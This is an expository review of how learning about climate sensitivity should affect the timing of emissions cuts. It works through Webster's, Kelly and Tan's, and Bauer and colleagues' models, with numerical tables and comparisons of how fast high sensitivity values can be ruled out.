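Learning later affects a planner's choice today only if that choice changes the damage from one more tonne of later emissions or the cost of avoiding it. If a tonne emitted in 2040 does the same damage and costs the same to avoid whatever she did in 2030, she can make the two decisions separately, and what she learns in between matters only for the second. She should still take into account the future harm from today's emissions, which may be enormous.

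A numerical version of the two-period problem shows the effect of such a link. Cutting n units in the first period again costs n²/2. If damages are high, each unit cut now avoids damage worth 8. In the second period the planner can also pay 100 for a programme of deep cuts, which avoids damage worth 200 if damages are high and none if they are low. To link the periods, suppose each unit cut now makes the later programme 4 cheaper, for example by improving the technology.

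| Probability of high damages | Does an early cut make later cuts cheaper? | First cut if she will not learn | First cut if she will learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | No | 2 | 2 |
| 25% | Yes | 2 | 3 |
| 75% | No | 6 | 6 |
| 75% | Yes | 10 | 9 |

Without the link, the planner cuts until the last unit costs as much as the damage she expects it to avoid, which is 8 times the probability of high damages, whether or not she will learn more later. With the link and a 25% chance of high damages, a planner who will not learn never makes the deep cuts, because they cost much more than the benefit of 50 she expects from them, so cheaper technology has no value to her. A planner who will learn has a one-in-four chance of wanting the deep cuts, so the saving of 4 from cheaper technology is worth 1 to her, and she cuts one more unit now.

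At 75% the effect reverses. A planner who will not learn is certain to make the deep cuts, so she counts the full saving of 4. One who will learn has a one-in-four chance of finding that damages are low and abandoning the programme, so her expected saving is only 3.

Webster explains the direction in terms of regret. When high damages are unlikely but possible, the planner would most regret discovering them after doing too little, so the prospect of learning makes her more cautious. He calls this the precautionary case. When she already expects high damages, she would most regret having spent money that proves unnecessary, which he calls the sunk cost case. O'Neill, Ermoliev and Ermolieva, in *Endogenous Risks and Learning in Climate Change Decision Analysis*, also find that learning can make early reductions more or less strict, depending on particular quantiles of the probability distributions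 (the values below which a given share of the probability lies).

### Webster's test in a larger model

Webster then looked for an effect of learning in MIT's Integrated Global System Model, which couples a twelve-region model of the world economy to a simplified model of the atmosphere and ocean. The industrialised countries choose how fast their emissions may grow from 2010 to 2019, then choose again for 2020 to 2100. They are uncertain about ECS (2.5 °C with 80% probability, 4.5 °C with 20%), ocean heat uptake and how much damage a given amount of warming does.

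The best policy for the first decade was to do nothing, with or without learning, but the information mattered a great deal later. There was an 80% chance that the planner would learn that damages were lower than expected and emit more after 2020, and a 14% chance that she would learn the opposite and emit less. Learning changed the first-decade policy, making it stricter, only when Webster raised the probabilities of high ECS and slow ocean uptake to 85% each and the probability of high damage costs to more than 95%, well outside expert opinion. Lengthening the first period to forty years or varying the discount rate from 0 to 10% made almost no difference.

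The prospect of learning could not have loosened policy in the main case, because the planner was already doing nothing. She also chose from a short list of discrete policies, which would hide small effects. Webster attributed the result to the weak links between periods in the model and warned against concluding that learning is irrelevant in reality. The model left out the effect of climate policy on innovation, a possible collapse of Atlantic Ocean circulation, and damage that jumps once warming passes a threshold. When he added a strong effect of early policy on later abatement costs, he got the same pattern as in the table above. Learning made no difference when the planner expected low damages, tightened early policy when she expected moderate ones, and loosened it when she expected high ones.

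His algebra also contains a mistake. His simplified example with a link between periods has no squared term for first-period emissions, so the formula he derives gives the emissions at which total cost is highest, not lowest. He used that formula to argue that the links in the MIT model are weak. His conclusion about the model still holds when the calculation is redone with the cost functions he fitted to it, which do contain the missing term. If high and low damages are equally likely and first-period costs are left out, the best first-period emissions are only about 0.2% lower with learning than without.

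### Carbon and capital are both hard to undo

As Webster recounts, Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that if some development does uncertain and irreversible damage, a planner who expects to learn more should do less of it in the meantime. Greenhouse gas emissions seem to fit this description, since some of the gases stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A government that learns it has emitted too much cannot take the gas back, and this favours lower emissions now.

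Abatement is hard to undo as well. A government that closes coal plants and builds a new electricity system cannot recover the money if ECS turns out to be low. Economists who study investment under uncertainty, such as Pindyck, conclude that when spending cannot be recovered, the prospect of learning favours waiting, which here means higher emissions now. Including learning reduced early abatement in Ulph and Ulph's (1997) climate model but increased it in Nordhaus's (1994).

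Carbon's long life in the atmosphere matters less for this argument than one might expect. Kolstad (1996) and Ulph and Ulph pointed out that the irreversibility of emissions constrains a planner only if bad news would make her want to push later emissions below zero. Suppose she planned to emit 8 units next period, then learns that damages are severe. If her best response is to emit 3, she can make up for her earlier excess by cutting a little further. In their models, damages were never severe enough for her to want emissions below zero. Webster disagreed that this was why learning had little effect, and argued that the models lacked strong links between periods.

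Sunk capital can be a reason to cut emissions early as well as a reason to wait. In the economic part of the MIT model, without early abatement, firms invest in new carbon-emitting equipment, some of which they cannot convert later, and this makes later cuts more expensive. A coal plant is as much a sunk investment as a wind farm, so a growing economy that has to build one or the other commits capital even if it waits to cut emissions.

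### The case for waiting

Climate scientists were already having this dispute in 1991. Webster and Jacoby (2000), in *Should we wait for more data?*, cite as an example Risbey and colleagues' exchange with Schlesinger and Jiang in the journal *Eos* that year.

People who favour waiting can accept that the planet is warming and that very high values of ECS are possible. They see climate policy as a long series of decisions, of which only the next has to be made now. Greenhouse gases accumulate over many decades, so a few years of extra emissions change the total very little. CO2 stands at about 430 parts per million and is rising by roughly 2.5 a year. Delaying for a decade a policy that would have cut that rise by a fifth adds about 5 parts per million, or about 0.05 °C of eventual warming if ECS is 3 °C and 0.08 °C if it is 5 °C. Meanwhile, the government keeps its money until it knows more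 about the benefits of spending it, and it may find cheaper technology by then. If it learns that the problem is worse than expected, it can cut emissions more sharply.

This view has serious support. Kelly and Tan cite Nordhaus's 2011 argument that severe climate change should be evident in the data within fifty years, which leaves time to reduce greenhouse gas concentrations. In their own simulations, the planner can also adjust her policy as she learns, and the prospect of learning roughly halves the extra emissions cuts she makes as insurance. Under Webster's probabilities, a policy based on the average had a four-in-five chance of later looking too strict.

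The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the planner can change course quickly. Weitzman, whom Kelly and Tan also cite, replied that the climate has so much inertia that learning should count for less, since concentrations would be slow to fall after bad news. Governments are also slow to change. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), a trade magazine's report on a paper in decision analysis, describes the argument that political systems mostly move in small steps. If so, a government that starts with a lax policy will find it hard to reach a strict one, so the paper recommends larger near-term cuts as a hedge. In Webster's terms, politics links the periods in a way that the economic models leave out.

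In *Learning and climate change* (2006), O'Neill and 16 co-authors reported a clear consensus that "the prospect of learning does not support the postponement of emissions reductions today." The co-authors included Webster, Kolstad and Alistair Ulph, whose modelling results had not all agreed. The statement draws on work about political agreements, adaptation and how learning could lead scientists astray, as well as the optimal timing of cuts.

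The statement seems right as a reply to people who treat future knowledge as a sufficient reason to postpone action, but it would be too strong as a claim that learning never justifies smaller early cuts. The regulator in Karp and Zhang's paper, published the same year, abates significantly less when he expects to learn, and so does Kelly and Tan's planner. But Kelly and Tan's planner still emits less than she would if she were certain of the average ECS, so expecting to learn gives her no reason to put off cuts altogether.

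### What slow learning adds

Slow learning most weakens the claim that delay adds little warming, because that claim covers only one decade. If the government still doesn't know the ECS when the decade is over, the same reasoning will support another decade of delay, and then another. Ten such delays, each adding 5 parts per million, would add nearly 0.5 °C of eventual warming at an ECS of 3 °C, and about 0.8 °C at 5 °C. The actual increase would be larger, because a policy begun at the start would probably have become stricter over the century.

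Slow learning is not by itself a reason to cut emissions now. A planner who will learn nothing before her next decision is in Webster's no-learning case, where her best policy depends on the damages and costs she expects. In his main simulations, that policy was to do nothing for the first decade. In the numerical example, a planner who sees a 25% chance of high damages cuts 3 units if she will learn and only 2 if she won't, so slower learning loosens her policy. If the chance is 75%, slower learning raises her cut from 9 units to 10. Anyone who argues for strict policy because learning is slow therefore has to say which of these situations the world is in.

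Webster thought the dispute over waiting was really about climate damages and the cost of cutting emissions. People who call for delay mostly expect small damages and expensive cuts, while people who call for action expect the opposite, and both would keep their recommendations if they changed their minds about the speed of learning. This is probably true of much of the public debate. It is less true of the fat upper tail of climate sensitivity, where a planner's willingness to pay for insurance depends on how long the danger will remain plausible, and so on the time to partial rather than full learning.

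## Kelly and Tan: ruling out the worst cases before the exact value is known

A planner can insure against extreme warming without knowing the exact ECS, but she needs to know when she can stop worrying about the highest values. In Kelly and Tan's model, she needs about 80 years to learn the ECS to within 5%, but only about 9 to 15 years to rule out the very high values. This result is the strongest challenge to the view that learning is too slow to matter for policy.

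These learning times come from Kelly and Tan's April 2013 draft, where they call the faster kind "partial learning". In the 2015 published version, they call it "tail learning" and report the same effects on policy.

### Fifty possible planets

The model starts in 2005, with 0.73 °C of warming and greenhouse gases 36% above their preindustrial level. The planner's best estimate of ECS is 2.76 °C, and b1 is her only unknown. Kelly and Tan chose 50 possible true values of ECS and ran the model 150 times for each, with different random weather each time. In each run, they looked for the year from which the planner could reject an ECS 1.5 °C or more above her current best estimate without a later run of hot years reversing that rejection. They then averaged the results, weighting each true value by its probability under the prior, so an ECS of 3 °C counts far more than one of 10 °C.

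| Average years until the planner can | One-equation climate | With an ocean layer |
|---|---|---|
| Reject very high ECS, 99% confidence | 9.0 | 15.8 |
| Reject very high ECS, 99.9% confidence | 14.6 | 24.4 |
| Reject values 5% too high or too low, 95% confidence | 85.4 | 110.5 |

The draft's figures are not entirely consistent. Its introduction gives about 17 years for the 99.9% level, but its results give 14.6, and its text gives 79.7 years for full learning. Neither discrepancy affects the main finding that partial learning takes a fraction of the time full learning does.

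When Kelly and Tan count the first rejection whether or not it lasts, the averages for the one-equation climate fall to 6.9 and 10.4 years. The planner cannot tell at the time which rejections will last, so she might relax a few years too early.

### Why the high values go first

In Kelly and Tan's model, a planner can learn that a climate disaster is unlikely without seeing one. Ordinary years count as evidence, because a very sensitive planet would have produced hotter ones. Kelly and Tan use this to explain why the intuition that she should learn about extreme warming slowly, because extremes are rare, fails in their model.

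Suppose greenhouse gases stay at their 2005 level. After five years, the one-equation climate model reaches about 1.16 °C of warming if ECS is 2.76 °C and about 1.56 °C if it is 4.26 °C. A year's weather shock is about 0.11 °C, so a planner who sees 1.16 °C already has good evidence against the higher value, but almost none about whether ECS is 2.7 or 2.8 °C.

Measured in b1, the tail is about seven times as far from her best estimate as the edge of the 5% band. But both distances shrink as the true ECS rises:

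| True ECS (°C) | b1 | b1 where the tail starts | Distance to the tail | Distance to a 5% error | Years to partial learning (99.9%) | Years to full learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.024 | 5 | 57 |
| 2.76 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.018 | 7 | 64 |
| 5.00 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 16 | 106 |

The learning times come from Kelly and Tan, and the distances are calculated from their values of b1 and b2. If the true ECS is 5 °C, the planner has to tell 0.81 from 0.85, which takes seven to eight times as much information as telling 0.65 from 0.77 at an ECS of 2.76 °C. But partial learning takes only a little over twice as long. The more sensitive planet also warms more, towards 2.2 °C at 2005 concentrations instead of 1.2 °C. Adding up the yearly information by hand, with concentrations held at their 2005 level, gives about 7 years for an ECS of 2.76 °C and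 17 for 5 °C, close to the simulated times.

At still higher values, the extra warming no longer makes up for the shrinking distance. If the tail starts at 10 °C, which means an ECS of 8.5 °C, partial learning takes almost 50 years, and towards the top of the range that Kelly and Tan simulated it takes 90 years or more. These cases barely affect the average of 9 to 15 years, because the prior gives an ECS above 8.5 °C a probability of only 3 or 4%. They matter more to a planner buying insurance, because they are the cases she is insuring against. In those cases, she would remain uncertain for much longer than the average.

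On such a planet, though, she would spend most of the 90 years distinguishing very high values of ECS from even higher ones, and she would already have a strong reason to cut emissions.

### What the insurance costs

Kelly and Tan compare three planners with the same best estimate of climate sensitivity, 2.76 °C. The first is certain of it, the second is uncertain but expects to learn, and the third is uncertain and knows her beliefs will never change. In the first year, the planner who expects to learn emits 19% less than the certain planner, and the one who will never learn emits 38% less. Their carbon taxes are about $37 a ton for the certain planner, $46 with learning and $60 without.

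A planner who is uncertain about climate sensitivity cuts emissions more than one who knows it. The extra cuts are insurance against very high temperatures, which she cannot rule out. She cuts less now if she expects to learn, because she can cut more later if sensitivity turns out to be high.

The premium also disappears quickly. If the true ECS is 2.76 °C, the learning planner's emissions are within 5% of the certain planner's after 8 years and within about 1% after 16. Full learning takes 64 years, so for nearly half a century she acts almost as if she already knew the ECS. Kelly and Tan conclude that she has reason to insure only against the tail, and that once she has rejected it, the remaining uncertainty hardly affects her emissions.

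This seriously weakens the argument that slow learning justifies strict policy. A learning time of 80 years, or of thousands, is the time needed to reach a precision that a planner may not need. But the result does not support waiting either, because the planner who learns makes extra emissions cuts at the start, as insurance, and relaxes them as the worst cases become less likely. A government that postponed action until it had ruled out the tail would go without this insurance in the years when it is optimal in the model.

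The premium depends on how much the planner cares about the future and how bad she expects extreme warming to be. When Kelly and Tan raised the weight she gives each year, relative to the year before, from 0.95 to 0.97, the emissions premium rose to 47% without learning and 36% with it. Learning then removed only about a quarter of the premium instead of half. A patient planner wants large cuts for most of the values ECS might have, so expecting to learn the true value changes her plans less.

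Kelly and Tan's damage function is also mild at high temperatures: 10 °C of warming destroys about 26% of output. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) criticised a standard function that gives a 19% loss at that temperature, and noted that even a fat tail has little effect on policy unless damages become much worse at the extremes. Kelly and Tan expect higher damages to increase the value of both insurance and learning. Their premiums of 38% and 19% are therefore better taken as evidence that the premium is substantial than as estimates of what it should be.

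### When the prospect of learning raises the premium

Hwang, Reynès and Tol (2017), in *The effect of learning on climate policy under fat-tailed risk*, also found that a decision-maker who can learn makes smaller emissions cuts than one who cannot, using a model with a fat-tailed prior for ECS. Learning reduces the cuts more when the fat tail has increased them more. According to Conte and Kelly, the uncertain feedbacks in that model affect temperature more slowly than in Kelly and Tan's, so learning is slower and policy responds less to new beliefs. The planner can still correct course, but later. This agreement is some reassurance that the result doesn't depend on Kelly and Tan's timing, although both models rely on Bayesian updating from temperature data.

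Jensen and Traeger, in *Structure, Shocks, and Speed*, show that learning has two opposing effects on the premium. A planner who expects to learn expects her uncertainty to shrink, which lowers the premium. But she also knows that her best estimate will move, without knowing which way. These movements, which Jensen and Traeger call "updating shocks", work against the effect of the shrinking variance.

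With Kelly and Tan's numbers, the shocks can be large. At 1 °C of warming, one year of data cuts the variance of the planner's beliefs about b1 from 0.0169 to about 0.0071. Seen from the start of the year, the reduction of 0.0098 is the variance of next year's best estimate, so that estimate will typically move by about 0.10. If her estimate of b1 rises by that much, her estimate of ECS rises from 2.76 to 3.9 °C, and if it falls by that much, her estimate of ECS falls to 2.1 °C.

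Learning might call for more caution because it lets bad news accumulate. After a hot year, a planner whose beliefs never change treats the heat as bad luck that will pass, but a planner who learns raises her forecast for every later year. In Kelly and Tan's simulations, the lower variance and the freedom to respond evidently outweigh this effect, since the prospect of learning halves the premium. Learning may not always halve it, or even reduce it, because Jensen and Traeger warn that seemingly similar ways of modelling learning can produce very different premiums.

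*Beliefs, evidence, and climate action* (2026) compares the last two assessments of ECS by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research. The later assessment has a narrower likely range. How a policymaker responds to the narrower range depends on what they believed before. The paper finds that, with Bayesian updating, a policymaker whom the earlier evidence had not convinced may be more likely to invest in clean energy after the later assessment. Taken at face value, the narrower range would make a policymaker less willing to act, as in Kelly and Tan's model when the tail shrinks.

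### Weitzman and Nordhaus on changing course

Kelly and Tan were responding to a dispute between the economists Martin Weitzman and William Nordhaus. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that the tail remains fat even after Bayesian learning, and that its consequences can easily outweigh those of discounting. His "dismal theorem" holds that, under certain conditions, the expected loss from such a risk has no upper limit. On this argument alone, ten years of temperature data would not change how much the planner should pay.

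Kelly and Tan agree that the tail never becomes thin. They cap ECS to avoid the infinite loss, so what matters is how much probability the tail contains. Under the prior, the probability density at b1 = 1, the value that produces the tail, is about 3% of its peak. After ten years of data on a planet with an ECS of 2.76 °C, the standard deviation of b1 is about 0.03. A value of one is then more than 11 standard deviations away, and its density is less than 10⁻²⁷ of the peak. The tail contains almost no probability, although it is still fat by definition.

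Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, distinguishes weak from strong tail dominance. Suppose a city sets its building code for the worst earthquake in a hundred years, then considers the worst in a thousand, then in ten thousand. Tail dominance is weak if the safe distance from the fault soon stops growing, so that the tail matters but the city can still choose a best policy. It is strong if the distance keeps growing however rare the earthquakes become, in which case no best policy exists. Nordhaus thought that nobody had shown climate change to be a strong case. With the cap, Kelly and Tan's planner faces a weak one.

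Weitzman's concern still matters even with the cap. His 2011 article compared a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution that both put a 15% probability on an ECS of 4.5 °C or more. The probability of 10 °C or more was 1.4% with the fat tail and less than one in a million with the thin one. With the fat tail, stabilising greenhouse gases at 700 parts per million instead of 400 raised the chance of eventually reaching 10 °C of warming from 0.2% to 3.2%. He took such numbers as a sign that the main purpose of limiting concentrations is insurance, and Kelly and Tan's first-year results support him on that point.

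Weitzman and Nordhaus disagreed about how much the insurance should shrink when the planner expects to learn. Weitzman worried that bad news about ECS would come too late, because greenhouse gases are slow to leave the air. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, thought there would be time for a mid-course correction.

Kelly and Tan's simulations support Nordhaus. In their model, only 0.83% of the excess greenhouse gas leaves the air each year, so half of it would still be there 83 years after emissions stopped. Even so, when the true ECS is 5 °C, it takes only 17 years for the planner's emissions to come within about 1% of the level she would choose if she knew the true value. By then she has emitted too much, and to make up for it she emits 0.6 to 0.7% less than a fully informed planner for decades. The correction is small because 16 years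 of excess emissions are small compared with the total already in the air.

But the simulated planner can change policy much faster than a real government could. If she knew that ECS was 5 °C, she would cut emissions by 52% immediately and by 72% in the long run. The learning planner has to get close to that path in less than two decades, and in the model the cost of her cuts depends on their size but not their speed. The model also has no tipping points or irreversible damage. Kelly and Tan accept that these would increase the insurance and reduce the amount that learning saves, since the planner might not be able to undo an early mistake.

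Conte and Kelly add two arguments on Nordhaus's side. First, the planner does not need to bring temperature all the way back to her original target, because a high ECS makes any given temperature more expensive to reach and the best target warmer. Second, feedbacks that are slow to detect are also slow to warm the planet, so she has longer to respond. Roe and Bauman, in an abstract on Bauman's website Stand-Up Economist, also emphasise the ocean's enormous thermal inertia and the long timescales that come with a high ECS.

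The second argument works only if the planner can use the extra time to lower concentrations. Slow warming postpones the damage, but it also hides how much warming the gases already in the air will eventually cause. A planner who waits for evidence in the temperature record keeps adding to that warming. Conte and Kelly cite work showing that the lag between policy and the climate's response makes stabilisation difficult even in the short run. So the inertia that gives Nordhaus's planner more time also strengthens Weitzman's reason for not relying on that time.

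### How far the result depends on the model

Kelly and Tan ran what climate scientists call a perfect-model experiment, in which the planner interprets the data using the same equations that produced them. She knows everything about those equations except b1. Three of her advantages are open to question.

The model's weather shocks are independent from year to year. If half of each shock carried over into the next year, a year of data would contain only a third as much information about b1. On a planet with an ECS of 2.76 °C, the hand-calculated time for partial learning would then rise from 7 years to about 16. Full learning would also slow down and would still take much longer, so persistent weather alone doesn't overturn the result.

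The planner also has only one unknown. Kelly and Tan say that several uncertainties at once would slow learning in general, but that they do not know how much this would affect partial learning. In the one-equation climate model, uncertainty about b2 might matter little, because errors in the two coefficients largely cancel in the ECS. Uncertainty about ocean heat uptake is a much bigger problem, because a planner who does not know it may be unable to tell an ECS of 2.5 °C from one of 5 °C, which would keep her from completing partial learning.

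Each degree of surface warming makes the planet radiate about 1.45 watts per square metre more to space if ECS is 2.76 °C and 0.94 if it is 4.26 °C, a difference of 0.51. Even with a perfect record of surface temperature and forcing, she can work out only the sum of that radiation and the heat going into the ocean. Ignoring her prior on ECS, she can reject the higher value with 99% confidence only if she knows the ocean's uptake per degree with a standard deviation of roughly 0.22 or less. If she is less sure than that, more years of surface temperatures will not help until that uptake changes.

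Kelly and Tan tested a version of their model with an ocean layer, and partial learning still took only 16 to 24 years. They concluded that slow ocean processes make little difference because the ocean's temperature barely changes from year to year. However, their planner knows how fast heat passes between the surface and the ocean, so she can allow for it. Their ocean also responds too quickly. With the coefficients printed in the draft, if the surface temperature is held constant, the ocean closes 30% of the temperature gap between them each year. If the two coefficients were printed the wrong way round, which would better fit the description of a slow ocean, it would close 5% a year and take about 14 years to get halfway. The real deep ocean is far slower, and Bauer and colleagues attribute the difficulty of learning high values of ECS to uncertainty about how it responds. The test therefore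 doesn't show whether partial learning would still be this fast if the planner didn't understand the ocean's delay.

The planner's last advantage is that the feedbacks never change. If the loss of polar ice made the planet more sensitive a century from now, scientists might learn nothing about it from today's temperatures. Kelly and Tan reply that scientists could still learn about such a change in advance if they can observe the process behind it, for instance by measuring how much sunlight the planet reflects as ice melts. That is a reasonable answer, but it relies on evidence that their planner never uses.

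The ranking of the two learning times is therefore more certain than the times themselves. Ruling out an ECS that is 1.5 °C too high will take less precision than estimating the true value to within 5%, unless the true value is extremely high. Whether ruling it out takes 15 years or most of a century depends largely on how well scientists know the ocean's properties, which Kelly and Tan's planner knew from the start.

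## Experiments with simulated future observations

Kelly and Tan's planner knows how the ocean takes up heat. Climate scientists have run similar experiments with an observer who does not know this but can measure the ocean's heat content as well as the surface temperature. The observer learns ECS more slowly than the planner does, and takes longest when ECS is high.

These are also perfect-model experiments. The modeller picks a true ECS, simulates future temperatures and ocean heat content with random weather, and hides the true value from an observer who updates her beliefs as the records arrive. Repeating this with other true values shows how the speed of learning depends on ECS. Because the observer uses the right equations, the learning times are mostly best cases.

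*Historical and future learning about climate sensitivity* (Urban et al., 2014) used this method to find when an observer could tell pairs of ECS values apart. The last column below, which was calculated separately, gives the difference in r between the two planets if a doubling of CO2 adds 3.8 watts per square metre. Here r is the extra heat that a planet radiates to space for each degree of surface warming.

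| ECS values to tell apart | Year by which the observer can do so | Difference in r (W/m² per °C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 3 °C | 2030 | 1.3 |
| 3 and 4.5 °C | 2040 | 0.4 |
| 4.5 and 6 °C | 2065 | 0.2 |

The values in each pair are 1.5 °C apart, but the difference in r shrinks from one pair to the next, so the same gap in ECS becomes harder to detect in the data. Urban and colleagues attribute the slow learning at high ECS to the ocean, which takes longer to respond on a more sensitive planet. They note that learning is slowest in the cases of greatest concern, which may affect the choice between waiting and taking precautions.

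The middle row comes closest to Kelly and Tan's partial learning, which also requires the planner to reject values 1.5 °C too high. Their planner did this in 9 to 15 years on average, whereas 2040 was 26 years away when Urban and colleagues published. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different statistical tests. Urban and colleagues consider their dates optimistic because they assume measurements of heat throughout the ocean, but also pessimistic because their observer sees only global totals and uses simple physics.

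### An observer who is unsure of everything

Most experiments of this kind leave only a few properties of the climate uncertain. Bauer and colleagues made all the parameters of their model uncertain, including the heat capacity of the deep ocean. They believe theirs is the first study of learning rates to do so. They argue that fixing some properties hides how errors can offset one another, and so distorts the estimated learning time.

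Their model divides the climate into a surface layer, which includes the upper ocean, and a deep ocean. With T1 and T2 for the warming of the two layers and C1 and C2 for their heat capacities, the model is

C1 × (yearly change in T1) = F − r·T1 − u·(T1 − T2) + noise

C2 × (yearly change in T2) = u·(T1 − T2)

where F is the radiative forcing and u is the heat that passes into the deep ocean for each degree by which the surface has warmed more than the deep water. In the first equation the model also multiplies u by a correction factor of about 1.6, because a watt that enters the deep ocean cools the surface more than the loss of a watt of forcing would.

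The observer doesn't know r, u, either heat capacity, the correction factor or the strength of the forcing from CO2 and aerosols. Her prior for most of these has a standard deviation of 30% of its central value. She also has to work out how much of each year's temperature is natural variability, which partly carries over from one year to the next.

No simple formula gives the posterior for so many unknowns, so Bauer and colleagues drew 500 sets of starting guesses at random from the prior. For each set, a computer searched for the values that best balanced staying close to the guesses with matching the simulated records. The spread of the 500 results, excluding the few that never fitted the data, approximates the posterior.

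The simulated records start in 2020 and follow a middle-of-the-road emissions scenario. Climate sensitivity becomes easier to estimate in this scenario because CO2 keeps accumulating, which makes the warming stand out more from natural variability, and because aerosol pollution declines and so masks less of the warming.

With a true ECS of 3 °C and a true TCR of 1.6 °C, simulated data from 2020 to 2050 shrink the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles by 42% for ECS and 65% for TCR. The median estimates are close to the truth, at 2.86 °C and 1.56 °C. The range for warming in 2100 shrinks from 1.6 °C to about 0.5 °C. These gains are substantial, but the ECS range is still about 2.4 °C wide, because the priors that the paper lists imply an initial range of roughly 2 to 6 °C.

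The observer estimates ECS better on a less sensitive planet. By the end of the century, her estimate there is within 7% of the true value, with a range of 1.16 °C. When the true ECS is about 5 °C, her estimate is still about 16% off after eighty years of data, with a range of 2.9 °C. That estimate is probably too low, because the prior centres on 3 °C, and if so it would be near 4.2 °C. By contrast, her estimate of TCR ends within 1.5% of the true value on every planet tested, and by 2050 its range has already shrunk to between 33% and 44% of its initial width.

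The results are similar with wider priors, so they do not seem to depend on the 30% figure. But they probably depend on the assumption that r stays constant. In reality, the heat the planet radiates depends partly on which regions warm first, and Bauer and colleagues expect that including this effect would slow the learning.

### The fast and slow responses

TCR is easier to learn because the planet warms in two stages. The surface layer adjusts to a change in forcing in about 10 years, while the deep ocean takes about 200. Whatever the true ECS, most of the warming this century comes from the fast response, so this century's data mainly constrain that response. In the experiments, thirty years of observations greatly reduced the uncertainty about fast warming but barely changed the uncertainty about slow warming.

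The relative size of the two stages follows from r and u. If F2 is the forcing from a doubling of CO2, the fast warming is about F2/(r + u), which is roughly the TCR, and the total is the ECS, F2/r. The slow part is the difference between them, and dividing it by the fast part gives

slow warming / fast warming = u/r.

A very sensitive planet has a small r, so its slow warming is large relative to its fast warming. The table below shows this with numbers calculated from Bauer and colleagues' central values. The calculation includes the correction factor, which they omit from their short derivation of the ratio.

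| ECS (°C) | Fast warming, roughly the TCR (°C) | Slow warming (°C) | Slow share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 37% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 47% |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 54% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 59% |

In their full simulations the slow share rises from about 42% when ECS is low to 56% when it is high.

Between the second and last rows, ECS rises by 2 °C but fast warming rises by only 0.4 °C, so most of the difference between a dangerous planet and an average one will appear after this century. Suppose the observer learns the fast warming exactly but knows only that u, after the correction, lies between 0.9 and 1.3. With that uncertainty about the ocean, she can place a true ECS of 3 °C between 2.6 and 3.5 °C, but a true ECS of 5 °C only between 3.9 and 6.7 °C.

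Measurements of ocean heat would let the observer calculate r almost directly if she knew the forcing. She could subtract the heat going into the ocean from the forcing and divide the remainder by the surface warming. But Bauer and colleagues' observer does not know the forcing, and on very sensitive planets she tends to settle on a forcing that is too strong and an r that is too large. These errors offset each other in this century's temperatures, so the data do little to correct them.

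Since ECS and TCR are almost equal in the one-equation climate model, Kelly and Tan's learning times may be a better guide to TCR than to ECS.

### What temperature records alone can rule out

Bauer and colleagues' observer begins with a prior that already makes an ECS of 10 °C very unlikely. In *Estimating trends in the global mean temperature record*, Poppick, Moyer and Stein (2018) estimated sensitivity without a prior or ocean data, by fitting a model with a single response time to the temperature record from 1880 to 2015. To measure the uncertainty, they simulated many artificial records from the fitted model, re-estimated the sensitivity from each, and looked at the spread of the estimates.

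Their best estimate was 1.8 °C per doubling of CO2. This measures warming over about a century, so it should be lower than the ECS. The 90% interval ran from 1.5 to 3.0 °C, but the 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 690 °C. They do not believe the upper figure. When forcing rises smoothly, a very sensitive planet that responds very slowly produces nearly the same record as a less sensitive planet that responds quickly, so the data cannot rule out extreme values.

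This is close to Leach's problem, but his planner could learn about persistence by watching chance warm years fade. Poppick and colleagues model the persistence of natural variability separately from the response to forcing, so watching a warm spell fade doesn't show how persistent that response is.

They then extended the record with simulated temperatures under a scenario of very high emissions, keeping the true sensitivity at 1.8 °C:

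| Record ends in | 95% interval for sensitivity (°C per doubling) | Warming above preindustrial by then (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.5 to 16 | 1.3 |
| 2050 | 1.6 to 11 | 2.2 |
| 2075 | 1.6 to 2.8 | 3.1 |
| 2100 | 1.7 to 2.0 | 3.9 |

The simulated observations establish a lower bound on climate sensitivity almost immediately, but a useful upper bound takes roughly another 50 years, by which time the planet has warmed by about 3 °C. Cutting emissions would weaken the signal, so the wait would probably be longer. The calculation also assumes that past and future forcing are known, which makes learning easier.

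Climate scientists can also use evidence other than temperatures. Poppick and colleagues point out that the climates of the distant past are evidence against the extreme values, and that an upper limit of about a century on the response time would greatly reduce the uncertainty. Their 50-year figure is therefore too long as a forecast of when scientists will rule out those values.

### Which sensitivity a policy needs

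How long a government would have to wait depends partly on whether its policy is based on ECS or TCR. Bauer and colleagues note that models of long-run policy often use ECS, while short-run policies often rely on a carbon budget, the amount of CO2 the world can still emit before passing a temperature limit. This budget depends on the transient response, so they expect learning to matter more for policies based on carbon budgets.

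A government that wants to limit warming in 2100 mostly needs to know TCR, and by 2050 it could predict the temperature in 2100 to within a range of about half a degree. Of the results in these experiments, this is the most favourable to waiting. The prediction may still come too late for a strict target, since warming in Poppick and colleagues' high-emissions simulation has already reached 2.2 °C in 2050.

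ECS matters when a government decides what concentration of greenhouse gases to leave in the air permanently. On planets with an ECS of 3 and 5 °C, doubling CO2 produces fast warming of 1.6 and 2.0 °C respectively, a difference that a government might treat as minor. If CO2 stays doubled, the eventual warming differs by 2 °C. Weitzman's argument for limiting concentrations as insurance was about eventual warming, which takes the longest to learn.

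The weight a government gives the slow warming depends on its discount rate. At 3% a year, harm that occurs in 200 years counts for about 0.3% of its size, so uncertainty about the deep ocean hardly affects today's policy and the government can rely on TCR. At 1%, the same harm counts for about 14%, and the government has to choose its policy before it learns the equilibrium climate sensitivity.

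### When the range widens

In one of Bauer and colleagues' results, the observer's range for ECS after thirty years of data is between 40% and 109% of its initial width, depending on the true value. The range shrinks least when ECS is high, and in the worst case it widens, so she appears to know less than she did at the start.

Hannart, Ghil and colleagues (2013) named this effect in *Disconcerting learning on climate sensitivity and the uncertain future of uncertainty*. In disconcerting learning, scientists understand the climate better but become less certain about it. Hannart and colleagues distinguish this from negative learning, in which beliefs move away from the truth. Either can happen without the other.

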